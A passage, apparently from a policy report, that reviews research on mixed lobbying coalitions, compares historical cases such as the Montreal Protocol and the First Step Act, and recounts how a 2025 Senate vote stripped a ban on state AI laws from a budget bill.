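success = a + b(diversity) + c(salience) + d(diversity × salience)

If two coalitions lobby on the same issue and one is a unit more diverse than the other, the terms a and c(salience) are the same for both, so their success differs by b + d(salience). In Junk's results, diversity has a negative effect at low salience and a positive effect at high salience, so b is negative and d is positive. The disadvantage shrinks as more lobbyists become active on the issue, and diversity becomes an advantage once salience exceeds −b/d.

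The following example uses invented numbers. Diversity runs from 0 (every member represents the same kind of interest) to 1 (as mixed as possible), salience runs from 0 to 10, and success is a probability. The other values are a = 0.60, b = −0.30, c = −0.02 and d = 0.06.

| Salience (illustrative) | Effect of diversity, b + d(salience) | Uniform coalition succeeds | Mixed coalition succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
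| 1 | −0.24 | 58% | 34% |
| 5 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | +0.24 | 42% | 66% |

With these numbers the turning point is 5. A researcher who ignored salience would conclude that diversity made no difference if the issues studied were spread evenly around that point, and that it did harm if they were mainly obscure. Either conclusion would be right about the average in the sample, but the researcher would miss that diversity helps on salient issues.

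Allies may not benefit equally. In a companion study of 50 issues in the same five countries, Junk found that advocates who cooperated more thought they had more influence. The gain was largest for those who spent least on the issue and faded away for the best-resourced. These are the advocates' own estimates, and people who have put months into a joint campaign may be inclined to think it worked. But if the pattern is real, a small group has more to gain from the alliance than its rich partner does. Junk leaves open why rich groups join at all, though one suggested reason is that it improves their image.

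### Committees and agencies in the United States

Geoffrey Lorenz, an American political scientist, studied an earlier stage of lawmaking. Most bills in Congress die because a committee never takes them up, and the committee's chair largely decides which ones get time. Chairs don't want to waste that time on bills that will fail later, so in Lorenz's account they look at who is lobbying for a bill to judge its chances.

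Lorenz tested this on more than 4,700 bills introduced between 2005 and 2014, using public records of which organisations supported or opposed each one. He counted the different industries, causes and other interests on each side of a bill. Three drug companies would score 1, while a doctors' association, an insurer and a consumer group would score 3. He then subtracted the opponents' score from the supporters'.

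Bills with more varied supporters were more likely to get a markup (a session in which the committee amends the bill) or to leave the committee. Lorenz reports in LegBranch's *How divided government affects lobbyist influence in Congress* that large coalitions tended to do worse than small ones, other things being equal. Contributions from the political action committees of the interests on each side made no detectable difference. The effect of variety was moderate. In an early version of the analysis, a large increase in variety, about 18 additional kinds of interest, was associated with a 10 percent higher probability of committee consideration.

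Variety mattered more when the parties split control of the House, the Senate and the White House. This fits the theory, because a chair then has to satisfy more people and has more need to know in advance who will object.

LegBranch illustrates the argument with two Republican bills from 2017. Groups opposing the bill to repeal Barack Obama's health-care law represented far more interests than the groups supporting it, and the bill failed. Opponents of the tax cut outnumbered its supporters but represented a narrower range of interests, and the tax cut passed. Republicans were also more united on cutting taxes than on health care, so the comparison adds little to the statistics.

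After Congress passes a law, agencies often write the detailed rules. They publish a draft, invite comments and then decide what to change. *Diverse Lobbying Coalitions and Influence in Notice-and-Comment Rulemaking* (Dwidar, 2021) examined comments that organisations signed jointly on nearly 350 federal rules proposed between 2005 and 2015. Agencies favoured recommendations from coalitions that included different types of organisation. They did not favour coalitions that were bipartisan or dominated by business. Coalitions also had more influence when they were larger, when they had more resources and when the policy drew less attention.

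Descriptions of Dwidar's research disagree about whether bipartisan coalitions have more influence. Dodyk (2024), in *Information collusion in lobbying coalitions*, credits it with showing that partisan as well as organisational diversity predicts influence over rules. According to the summary from Dwidar's own university, Syracuse, bipartisan coalitions have no advantage. That summary is the better guide to the article on the 350 rules.

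Joining a coalition may achieve very little by itself. Dwidar (2021), in *Coalitional Lobbying and Intersectional Representation in American Rulemaking*, studied how groups that represent women, people of colour, Native nations and the poor advocate for the most disadvantaged of these people. Working in a coalition was not by itself associated with more influence, but organisational diversity was. *Power to the partner*, Dwidar's dissertation covering more than 12,000 organisations, found that minority advocates gained significantly when their coalitions contained more elite partners, while mainstream groups gained from coalitions in general. This seems to conflict with Junk's finding that weak groups benefit most, although Junk measured influence by advocates' own ratings and Dwidar by comparing the text of comments.

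As Dodyk summarises 2012 work by Nelson and Yackee, the coalitions that influenced federal rules were those whose members agreed on a position and could supply technical information. This suggests that agencies want more from a coalition than breadth. An official who must write a workable definition of a dangerous model needs somebody who knows how to test one, and a dozen more signatures from community groups won't provide that expertise.

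### Why these results can all be true

Differences in what the studies measure explain most of the apparent disagreement between Junk and Dwidar about salience, and between Lorenz and Dwidar about whether it helps to bring together people who usually disagree.

| Study | What makes a coalition diverse | Who decides | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junk | The social and economic interests of its members | Policymakers in five European countries | Getting the policy it wanted |
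| Lorenz | The number of industries, causes and other interests | Congressional committees | The committee takes up the bill |
| Dwidar | The types of organisation, with party measured separately | US federal agencies | The agency follows its recommendation |

Dwidar's finding on salience concerns how much influence coalitions have overall, while Junk's concerns how much diversity adds. In the equation, Dwidar's finding is about c and Junk's is about d. Both can be true, because c can be negative while d is positive. In the invented numbers above, for example, a uniform coalition does worse as salience rises, even though diversity becomes more useful. The two still disagree about obscure issues. Junk found that diversity hurt on these, while Dwidar reports a general advantage for organisational diversity at agencies, including on rules that few people follow.

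Party may matter less to agencies because their officials don't stand for election. A legislator who fears a primary challenge can use proof that conservatives support a bill, while an official drafting a rule is more likely to worry about whether it will work and whether somebody will sue. This is an interpretation rather than a finding, and Hanegraaff and colleagues note that researchers have rarely tested how institutions affect coalitions.

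In *Lobbying coalitions and their determinants*, Pritoni, Bitonti and Montalbano (2025) reviewed 80 articles published between 1985 and 2023 and found three meanings of "coalition". In 59 articles it meant a set of groups that coordinated their activity, in 12 it meant everyone on the same side, and in 6 it meant a formal organisation. Pritoni and colleagues say these differences make direct comparison impossible. Junk's coalitions are of the first type and Lorenz's are of the second, so some of the groups counted as allies in Lorenz's data may never have spoken to each other.

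The review is mostly about why groups join coalitions, but it also describes the evidence on whether they win as contradictory. Some prominent studies find that groups in coalitions have more success, and others find less. Junk's and Lorenz's results are good evidence that the type of coalition matters, but given this disagreement, they are not the settled view of the field.

### The trouble with cause and effect

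A varied coalition might help a bill pass, or it might form because the bill was popular and would have passed anyway. A sponsor who removes a bill's most expensive clause gains supporters and loses opponents, so the coalition grows and the bill advances without either causing the other. In a dataset, Idaho's bail bill, which passed unanimously in a weakened form, would look like a success for an unusual alliance.

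Groups also choose which bills to lobby on. An organisation with one lobbyist will prefer a bill that has a chance of passing, and will be especially selective when it has to risk its reputation by appearing with an old opponent. This makes mixed coalitions look more effective than they are.

Bias can also run in the other direction. Groups have more reason to look for unusual partners when they face a hard fight, and Lorenz found that bills had slightly more varied supporters when the interests opposing them gave more to campaigns. If varied coalitions take on harder cases, their record understates what they contribute, but nobody knows which bias is larger.

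Lorenz tried to address some of this by controlling for the number of groups lobbying on each bill, its cosponsors, and whether its sponsor sat on or chaired the relevant committee. He could not control for how mild or popular the bill was. His records also favoured newsworthy bills. About 21% of the bills he recorded left committee, compared with 7% of all bills.

The result on divided government seems to be better evidence, but it has two possible explanations. Variety may have mattered most then because chairs most needed information about a bill's prospects. Or variety may merely reflect how widely acceptable a bill is, and so predict success better under divided government because only widely acceptable bills get through.

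Some researchers have tried other methods. Haeder and Yackee studied more than 1,500 federal regulations reviewed by the White House budget office, to test their theory that lobbying is especially influential there when different groups agree. They used a selection model, which accounts for how cases entered the data when estimating their outcomes. Its conclusions are only as good as its assumptions about how the cases entered. *Lobbying Influence and Agenda Setting in Congress* gave congressional staff a simulated health-policy task and varied whether the coalition was credible. An experiment like this can separate the effect of the messenger from that of the proposal, but it doesn't reproduce the pressure that angry donors can create.

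The field has mostly relied on correlations, though, as Junk and Aizenberg point out in *Teaming up with strangers?* about research on why groups cooperate. The datasets also omit alliances that collapsed before their members agreed on a text, and no statistical adjustment can fill that gap. Mixed alliances probably collapse this way more often than uniform ones. A group deciding whether to start building a mixed alliance needs the success rate including those failures, which must be lower than the rate among coalitions that got as far as lobbying.

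### When partners hide bad news

The theory also assumes that agreement between unlike groups gives a policymaker accurate information about the proposal. Dodyk built a mathematical model in which such agreement can mislead. Two groups each want a policy adopted, and each can pay for a study of its merits. If they lobby separately for different policies, they compete, so each has to show its evidence. If they form a coalition behind one policy, they can show the favourable studies and withhold the rest. The policymaker can't treat a missing study as a bad sign, because studies cost money and the groups may never have commissioned it.

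One of Dodyk's examples starts with a 25% chance that a policy is good. A favourable study raises this to 60% and an unfavourable one lowers it to 10%. The rest follows by probability theory. Suppose the partners commission one study and, if it is unfavourable, a second, and show only a favourable result. A policymaker who sees a favourable result, but knows they may have hidden an unfavourable one, should put the chance at 51%. If her alternative has a 40% chance of being good, she accepts their policy. But in about a third of these cases the first study was unfavourable, the chance given both results was 33%, and she would have done better with the alternative.

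In the model, coalition partners agree to withhold an unfavourable study when they differ moderately and the policymaker's alternative is weak. When the alternative is strong, they need two favourable studies to persuade her, so they pool their evidence and she is better informed than before. The model has only two groups and leaves out a great deal, including any damage to their reputations if someone finds the missing study. Still, it gives a sceptical legislator a legitimate reason to discount a joint endorsement of a bill by an AI company and a safety group, since they may have agreed to withhold evidence.

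### Applying this to AI

AI policy is now salient in Junk's sense as well as the ordinary one, with companies, unions, child-safety groups and well-funded political organisations all competing over it. So on the big questions, such as whether federal law should override state law, the European results favour a mixed coalition. The level of salience at which mixed coalitions start to do better may be different in Washington, but these questions attract so many lobbyists that they are probably well above it.

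When an agency works out the details of a law, such as the definition of a reportable AI incident, few people outside the industry will follow the process, even if many of them voted with AI in mind. Dwidar's study is the closest match for this stage, and it suggests that different types of organisation should submit joint comments. Nelson and Yackee's work suggests including people with technical knowledge. A university laboratory, a company that tests models and a professional body of engineers would make a more useful alliance at this stage than a Democratic and a Republican campaign group.

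Lorenz's results become more relevant in January 2027, when Democrats will control both chambers of Congress and Donald Trump will still hold the veto. Those are the conditions in which the variety of a bill's supporters best predicted whether a committee would take it up. However, a bill that gets a markup may still fall far short of 60 votes in the Senate, and his data end in 2014. His finding about money also covers only contributions from political action committees to candidates, not independent spending, which can frighten legislators who never received a contribution.

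The research gives less support to an alliance between the populist left and the populist right, the kind that attracts most attention. Junk and Lorenz measured differences of interest rather than ideology, and Dwidar found no advantage for bipartisan coalitions. By Lorenz's measure, Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon speaking at the same event would not make a coalition more diverse unless they brought different industries or causes with them. A Senate bill needs votes from both parties, but these studies don't show that a bipartisan set of lobby groups is the way to get them.

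Mixed coalitions have also won on highly salient issues. *Power to the Partners* (Dwidar 2025) describes Kansans for Constitutional Freedom, a bipartisan coalition that in 2022 defeated a proposed amendment allowing Kansas legislators to ban abortion. But that coalition was trying to block a change, as was the alliance that defeated the ban on state AI laws in 2025. Its success is weaker evidence that a coalition could pass a frontier testing law, because the members would first have to agree on who runs the tests and what happens to a model that fails.

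## Earlier laws and treaties that needed sceptics

Officials leave memos and diaries behind, so case histories can sometimes show how a particular opponent came to agree, which statistics about coalitions can't. Five American cases are useful here: the 1987 Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, the 1991 Nunn–Lugar programme to secure Soviet weapons, the 2018 First Step Act on federal prisons, the 1963 treaty against most nuclear tests, and the cap-and-trade climate bill that failed in the Senate in 2010. The 1963 treaty gave supporters of a test ban only part of what they wanted.

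### DuPont, Reagan and the ozone layer

Manufacturers liked chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, insulating foam and spray cans because they were cheap, stable and non-toxic. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's supply, spent the next decade resisting most attempts to restrict them.

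In September 1986 DuPont changed sides and backed international limits. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, credits it with single-handedly breaking the industry's united front. British researchers had already reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica in 1985, and DuPont's own scientists had concluded that rising CFC production would cause significant ozone loss.

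Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, argue that commercial interest was also necessary. The main CFCs had earned little since the late 1970s. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for 5 to 10 times as much, with few rivals able to make them, but customers wouldn't switch unless governments restricted the cheaper CFCs. DuPont also thought that strict American rules were coming anyway, and a treaty would bind its European competitors too. Maxwell and Briscoe call this kind of alliance "the green and the greedy".

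In early 1987 sceptics in the Reagan administration, including the interior secretary, Donald Hodel, and officials from several other departments, reopened basic questions about the science and the cost. Declassified records published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that the president's Council of Economic Advisers, initially sceptical itself, helped to shift the debate in favour of cuts that May. Its economists estimated that a freeze followed by a 20% cut would avoid 992,900 American deaths, with benefits about 100 times the costs. They estimated that a further 30% cut would save another 78,700 lives, and thought it worthwhile too.

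George Shultz, the secretary of state, pressed for the president to decide. He warned that backing down would embarrass the United States abroad. The State Department also expected that, without a treaty, the courts would force cuts on American companies alone.

On 18 June 1987 Reagan wrote in his diary that he didn't have the answers. By 24 June he had approved every option that the State Department and the Environmental Protection Agency supported. Nobody knows exactly what happened in between, but Shultz and the economists are the most likely influences. The Iran–Contra scandal had also weakened the administration's conservatives that month. *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023) mentions another suggestion, that Reagan was thinking of his own skin cancers, which doctors had twice removed.

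The United States had asked for a 95% cut in CFCs. The Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer* reported that the treaty required a 50% cut by 1999, exempted developing countries for ten years and let the Soviet Union finish the plants it was building. David Doniger, an environmental campaigner, estimated the actual reduction at 35%. The Los Angeles Times' *Senate Ratifies Pact on Ozone* reported that the Senate approved the treaty 83 to 0 on 14 March 1988, after two minutes of debate. In 1990 governments agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000.

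When governments adopted the treaty, a DuPont spokeswoman said that alternatives to CFCs were five to seven years away and would cost two to five times as much. Her statement conflicts with the common explanation that the treaty succeeded because a cheap substitute already existed.

Dugoua tested the explanation by counting patents and scientific articles that mentioned 14 candidate substitutes, and comparing the counts with those for a control group of industrial chemicals unrelated to ozone. Few patents mentioned the substitutes before 1987. She estimates that the treaty increased the number of patents by about 400% and the number of articles by 500%, though a second method gave smaller increases of 135% and 180%. Patents rose gradually after governments signed, whereas they should have jumped immediately if companies had been hiding finished inventions.

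Dialogue Earth's *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, however, points out that DuPont had identified the leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. Both accounts can be right, because chemists knew which molecules to try long before they could make them safely and economically for every use. DuPont only had to expect the replacement to earn more than CFCs did, even if it wasn't cheap.

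Governments also acted to protect the ozone layer before the dispute about the risk was settled. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that thirty years of measurements had shown no significant ozone loss over the middle latitudes, and that most scientists then considered the Antarctic hole an anomaly. This should encourage AI safety advocates, who also have to ask for rules before there is proof of catastrophe, although the comparison is limited because the ozone negotiators could already point to the Antarctic hole.

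### Paying to dismantle Soviet weapons

In late 1991 the Soviet Union was breaking up and had about 30,000 nuclear weapons. Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, and Richard Lugar, a Republican, proposed using Pentagon money to help secure and destroy some of them. The vote was awkward for senators who didn't want to be seen sending defence money to Moscow.

NTI (2012), a security organisation that Nunn co-founded, recounts that senators "who disliked the politics" changed their minds after hearing from experts on the danger. The Senate approved the bill by 86 votes to 8 on 25 November, and all eight opponents were Republicans. Open Philanthropy's *Nunn-Lugar Report* gives some of the credit to research that the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded. Ashton Carter, a main author of a Harvard report on the subject, briefed both sponsors. Open Philanthropy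 does not settle whether the research shaped the law's details or mainly convinced the senators that they had to act quickly.

The bill's text also made concessions to the sceptics. The bill summary in Voteview's *102nd Congress > Senate > Vote 274* lists six commitments that the president had to certify before any aid could be sent. The recipient had to spend substantial resources of its own, let Americans verify the weapons' destruction, keep material from old warheads out of new ones, limit military modernisation, comply with arms-control agreements and respect human rights. The money came from existing defence accounts. A senator could therefore present the bill as a way to disarm an adversary under American inspection, which was much easier to defend than foreign aid.

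By May 2013 the programme had deactivated 7,616 warheads, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. It never convinced everyone, and the libertarian Cato Institute published an attack calling it wasteful and dangerous. Cooperation inside Russia had ended by early 2015. Roll Call (2015) reported that Congress had expected this and had already barred further work there after that fiscal year unless a new law authorised it. The arrangement had lasted more than twenty years, but it depended on continued support from both the US and Russian governments.

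### The First Step Act and the groups that held out

Senators Chuck Grassley, a Republican, and Dick Durbin, a Democrat, had tried more than once to pass a bill shortening federal prison sentences. According to the Brennan Center, a legal institute that campaigned for reform, the bill looked likely to stall again in early 2018 because Attorney General Jeff Sessions opposed it. The White House then brokered a smaller bill about prison conditions. Republican leaders wanted to leave out sentencing reform because they thought conservatives would never accept it.

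The Brennan Center and more than 100 civil-rights groups opposed the smaller bill, arguing that sentencing reform had enough votes to pass. They were right, and on 18 December 2018 the Senate voted 87 to 12 for a final version that included sentencing provisions.

Hopwood (2019), in *The Effort to Reform the Federal Criminal Justice System*, argues that reform groups had become better funded and more politically diverse, which gave members of Congress the "political cover" to vote yes. According to Reason's *Senate Passes White House-Backed Criminal Justice Bill by Wide Margin*, the American Civil Liberties Union and groups linked to the conservative Koch brothers both lobbied the day before the vote against hostile amendments from Republican senators Tom Cotton and John Kennedy. All the amendments failed.

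Donald Trump's support may explain the First Step Act's passage at least as much as the alliance of reform groups does. The groups had already been working together for some time without any action from the Senate. Sessions left office in early November 2018, Trump endorsed the bill a week later, and the Senate passed it about five weeks after that. The Washington Times (2018) reported that Trump had pressed Republican leaders to pass it that year. His support made it hard to call Republicans soft on crime for voting for the bill. Conservatives could also claim the idea as their own, since *Trump and Congress Earn a Conservative Victory With First Step Act* (Malcolm and Seibler, 2018) describes the law as modelled on reforms in Republican states.

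Both sides made concessions to reach the deal. Mother Jones' *The Senate Just Passed the Biggest Federal Prison Reform Bill* (2018) reports that Democrats had wanted the cuts in mandatory sentences to apply to people already in prison. Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, agreed to a vote only after the sponsors added amendments for some of his conservative colleagues. According to Good Morning America, the act reduced one mandatory minimum from 20 years to 15 and another from life to 25 years. The Intercept (2018) called the reforms "very real — just not very big". The ACLU welcomed the law but said it fell short.

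### What the test ban left legal

In 1958 diplomats began negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. The sceptics included generals, weapons scientists and senators who thought the United States needed tests to stay ahead, or expected the Soviet Union to cheat. In 1962 the four nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests, according to the Arms Control Association. After the Cuban missile crisis that October, both superpowers wanted to reduce tensions but still could not agree on inspections.

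Part of the problem was that experts weren't sure the instruments of the time could detect a secret underground test, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. The negotiators avoided this problem by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. They then finished it in ten days in July 1963, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19 on 24 September, as Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)* records.

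Experts disagreed about the treaty. Time reported that Edward Teller, one of the developers of the hydrogen bomb, told senators that signing it had been a mistake and ratifying it would be a far worse one. Glenn Seaborg, the scientist who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, which was responsible for making nuclear weapons, testified for the treaty. So did the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the head of the CIA.

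These witnesses did not ask senators to give up nuclear deterrence. According to a speech in the Congressional Record's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), the administration promised to keep America's lead through intensive underground testing, and Teller was the only witness to deny that the country was ahead and that the treaty was worth its risks.

Accepting deterrence probably helped scientists like Seaborg get a hearing, because nobody could dismiss them as enemies of the bomb. But Seaborg testified alongside the country's top military officer, so it is hard to say how much difference the scientists made. General Curtis LeMay, who saw "net disadvantages" in the treaty, was willing to go along with it once diplomats had initialled it. The Federation of American Scientists, which supported the treaty, thought the backing of Everett Dirksen, the Senate's Republican leader, was very important.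 Two powerful members of the Armed Services Committee came out against the treaty, apparently too late to change many votes.

The treaty ended American and Soviet tests in the atmosphere, which the National Security Archive counts as a significant success for public health. But it also made underground tests routine, which helped both countries keep developing weapons. The United Nations adopted a comprehensive test ban in 1996, but the US Senate rejected it 51 to 48, according to the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

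The Montreal Protocol was a partial deal too, yet governments turned it into a full phase-out within three years. New evidence of ozone loss was a major reason. Dugoua argues that the first cuts pushed companies into research, which made the next cuts cheaper to accept. The test ban, by contrast, reduced pressure for a second treaty because it removed the fallout that had frightened the public and gave the weapons laboratories a legal way to continue testing.

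A weak AI law might make a stricter one easier to meet if it makes developers build good tests, but it might be the last for decades if it merely calms the public.

### A broad alliance that lost

Under cap-and-trade, a government limits total emissions and issues permits that companies can buy and sell, so cuts happen where they cost least. The US Climate Action Partnership (USCAP), an alliance of large companies and environmental groups, was the main force behind the American cap-and-trade bill. Mother Jones' *Is Cap and Trade To Blame* lists large corporations, military groups, religious groups, legislators from swing states and both 2008 presidential candidates among the policy's supporters. The House passed the bill in 2009, but in July 2010 Harry Reid, the Democratic leader in the Senate, gave up on it without winning over any Republicans.

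The political scientist Theda Skocpol's *Naming the Problem* (2013), summarised in Harvard Magazine's *The failed effort to enact cap and trade legislation* (2013), blames the alliance's strategy. Democrats from states with coal or oil tended to vote against carbon limits, so the bill needed Republicans, and USCAP counted on its business partners to win their votes. USCAP concentrated on deals inside Congress and did little to organise supporters around the country. Skocpol also stresses how far the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, was pulling Republican politicians to the right, and a chief executive's support gave them little protection against that pressure.

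The Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, puts more weight on the recession, united opposition in the Senate and heavy spending by energy companies. A writer at Grist also blames the filibuster, which in practice means a bill needs 60 votes in the Senate. He argues that without the filibuster or the recession, the bill would have passed and everyone would now be praising USCAP's strategy.

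The recession and the filibuster can't fully explain why the climate bill failed, since Barack Obama got health-care and financial reform through the same Congress. They may still have hurt the climate bill more, because it could have raised energy prices and Democrats from coal states were already reluctant.

Skocpol explains convincingly why the companies failed to bring Republicans with them, but her claim that better organising would have won the missing votes is weaker, and In These Times also doubts it. USCAP had some reason to hope for Republican support. According to Policy Options, a dozen Republican senators were on record as favouring some kind of climate action, and in June 2008 a cap-and-trade bill with a Republican sponsor got 48 votes, with six absent senators also in favour.

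### Which conditions recur

Four conditions come up repeatedly in the successful cases.

| Case | A substitute for what the rule restricts | A security benefit | A sponsor the sceptics trusted | A narrow demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Expected, at a higher price | No, the benefit was to health | Shultz and Reagan's economists | Half of CFC use, with exemptions |
| Nunn–Lugar | Not needed | Yes | Nunn and Lugar | Aid with six conditions |
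| First Step Act | Not needed | Only public safety | Trump | Federal prisoners only |
| Test ban | Underground tests | Yes, supporters argued | Dirksen and military leaders | Underground tests stayed legal |
| Cap-and-trade | Not for many energy users | Military groups supported it | John McCain in 2008, no Republican senator by 2010 | No, it covered much of the economy |

A security benefit doesn't explain very well why the other efforts succeeded and cap-and-trade failed, since cap-and-trade had military supporters too. Perhaps the danger has to be imminent. Warheads in a collapsing country could have gone missing within months, while the worst effects of climate change were decades away.

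Cap-and-trade also had a trusted sponsor for a time. McCain introduced a bill in 2003 and was the Republican candidate for president five years later. By 2010 his party's politics had changed, and no Republican senator would take his place. So a good sponsor is partly a sign that a bill already has a chance. Advocates can look for one, but can't assume that any respected conservative could do what Trump did for the First Step Act.

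The availability of a substitute better explains the different outcomes. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would lack the conditions that had helped at Montreal, where a few producers stood to gain and the cost was spread thinly among their customers. Limits on carbon would instead concentrate the costs. DuPont again supported regulation, as a founding member of USCAP, but this time it had nothing to offer a senator from a coal state.

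Nunn–Lugar and the First Step Act needed no substitute because neither took a product away from anyone. Binding rules on frontier models might well take one away. AE Studio hopes to find techniques that make AI both safer and more capable, which would in effect be such a substitute.

The four successes involved narrow demands and the failure did not, but that is partly because sponsors trim bills to get them passed. Almost any law looks narrow beside what its advocates first wanted. Cap-and-trade, for example, was a compromise that let companies trade permits rather than telling each one what to do. The First Step Act is a more serious problem for the idea that narrow demands succeed, because reformers rejected the narrower bill and got a broader one. Their success doesn't prove that holding out is generally wise, but it shows that sceptics will sometimes accept more than the smallest demand.

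### Why five cases can't establish a rule

These five cases are well known because of how they ended, and four of them at least partly succeeded. A representative sample would contain many more failures, some of which probably also had a trusted sponsor and a narrow demand.

With so few cases, coincidences are also common. Suppose a condition has no effect on success and is present in four of the five cases. There is a one in five chance that the case without it is the failure, which would make the condition look decisive. With four such independent conditions, the chance that at least one will look decisive is 1 − 0.8⁴, or about 59%.

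The entries in the table also involve judgement, and it is easier to make them fit when the result is known. Somebody who had never heard of the test ban might not think of an underground explosion as a substitute. Luck also mattered. Reagan might have decided differently in a month without Iran–Contra, and the climate bill might have passed in a year without a recession. The Senate that voted 83 to 0 on ozone was also much less partisan than today's.

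Still, a single case can refute a general rule. Dialogue Earth cites a poll from the winter of 1987–88, while the ozone treaty was before the Senate, in which Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth out of 28 environmental problems. So a strict measure doesn't always need a worried public. The cap-and-trade bill failed in the Senate despite support from companies, churches and retired officers, so such an alliance is not always enough when the sceptics' own party has turned against a bill.

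## The alliance that stopped a federal ban on state AI laws

Fifteen years after the climate bill failed, an even more mixed alliance won in the Senate. Unions, evangelical churches, Republican governors, AI safety groups and Steve Bannon all opposed a ten-year ban on state AI laws, and on 1 July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove it from a budget bill. A few hours earlier, the alliance's members were still looking for the deciding vote, so the alliance was much weaker than the margin suggests.

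### How the ban got into the budget bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, proposed a pause on state AI regulation in May 2024, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. A year later, House Republicans put a ten-year version into the One Big Beautiful Bill, Donald Trump's package of tax cuts and spending. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing existing AI laws or passing new ones. Congress had replaced state rules with national ones before, as it did for trucking in 1994, but this time it offered no national rules. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who championed the ban in the House, had said that February, "We can't preempt something with nothing".

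The House passed the bill in May by a single vote. About two weeks later Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted that she hadn't known the ban was in the 940-page text. She threatened to vote no if the bill came back from the Senate with the ban still in it.

Budget bills need only a simple majority in the Senate, but the Byrd rule keeps out provisions that aren't mainly about the budget. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to federal broadband grants. In the revised version, a state that took any of $500 million in new money would have to stop regulating AI or risk losing its share of an existing $42.5 billion programme. The Senate parliamentarian, who applies the Byrd rule, accepted this, which surprised even veteran aides.

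Cruz's change shifted the burden towards Republican states. As Obsolete points out, the broadband programme was worth 22% of Montana's state budget but only 0.3% of New York's. New York's legislature had just passed a safety bill for frontier models, and the state could have turned down the new money and kept regulating. So the Senate's version threatened state rules on frontier models less than the original did, and gave rural conservatives more reason to object.

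### The weekend deal that collapsed

Opposition grew quickly in June. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) lists opponents as varied as the Teamsters union, the NAACP (a civil-rights organisation) and the National Association of Evangelicals. Forty state attorneys general also objected. Seventeen Republican governors (2025) asked congressional leaders on 27 June to remove the ban from a bill that the governors otherwise supported. They named the laws they wanted to keep, such as Arkansas's prohibition on sexually explicit AI images of real people.

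Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, the ban's most vocal Republican critic, reached a compromise with Cruz on Sunday 29 June. It cut the ban to five years and exempted laws on children's online safety and on the use of a person's voice or image. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a report that she also hoped Cruz would advance her Kids Online Safety Act.

That night the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a legal research group, published an analysis concluding that the exemptions probably wouldn't protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. The compromise also required that state laws place no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, which would give companies grounds to sue. Advocacy groups sent the analysis to Senate leaders on Monday.

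Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump's circle, spent Monday attacking the deal on Bannon's *War Room*. He told Nguyen, who reconstructed the day in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, that 3,000 people contacted their senators a total of 9,000 times. At about 8 p.m. Blackburn withdrew from the deal. An hour later she filed an amendment to remove the ban altogether, with the Democrat Maria Cantwell as co-sponsor. The Senate adopted it shortly after 4 a.m.

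### Four Republicans were enough

The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 Democrats, counting the independents who sit with them. If every Democrat voted to remove the ban, the amendment would need four Republican votes to pass, 51 to 49. Three would produce a 50–50 tie, and a tied amendment fails.

By Monday evening, three Republicans, Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, had brought the number of senators opposing the ban to 50. Susan Collins of Maine was the fourth Republican to oppose it. Nguyen writes that the ban was probably defeated once she signed the amendment.

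Yet 52 Republicans, including Cruz, voted to remove the moratorium, 48 more than necessary. Many had been waiting for Trump, who could have given them a reason to keep supporting it. Cruz claimed that Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement" (Andrews, *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through*). Davis says he texted Trump and urged him to stay neutral (AP, *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban*, 2025). Lobbyists expected a presidential statement at 1 a.m., but none came, and Republicans then had little reason to go on record for a provision that was going to lose.

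Cruz suggested adopting the amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reports that Blackburn asked for a recorded vote instead. Neil Chilson, a prominent supporter of the ban, later said the lopsided result let Republicans save face. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who opposed the ban, agrees in *AI moratorium stripped from BBB*. He adds that Thom Tillis, who cast the only vote against the amendment, was voting against every amendment on principle.

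The count a few hours earlier, about 51 to 49, is therefore a better estimate of how the Senate was divided. It may still be slightly off, since Republicans such as Ron Johnson, Kevin Cramer and Rick Scott had also voiced doubts and might have defected in a contested vote. The recorded vote probably did help opponents, who had feared that the Republican leader, John Thune, would restore the ban in a final package of amendments. That would have been hard to justify after 99 senators had rejected it.

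Republican leaders also had reason to give way because they had few votes to spare. According to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*, the whole budget bill passed the Senate 51 to 50, with Vice-President J.D. Vance breaking the tie, and the House 218 to 214. One more Republican no in the Senate, or two in the House, would have defeated Trump's main domestic bill. Keeping a provision that might lose even a couple of votes put the whole bill at risk, however many Republicans liked the provision.

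### Four reasons to oppose one ban

Opponents of the ban often gave several reasons at once, so it is hard to tell which one led them to oppose it. One way to separate the reasons is to ask what concession would have addressed each one.

| Reason | Who gave it | What might have won them over |
|---|---|---|
| States' rights | Republican governors, Greene | Leaving states free to legislate |
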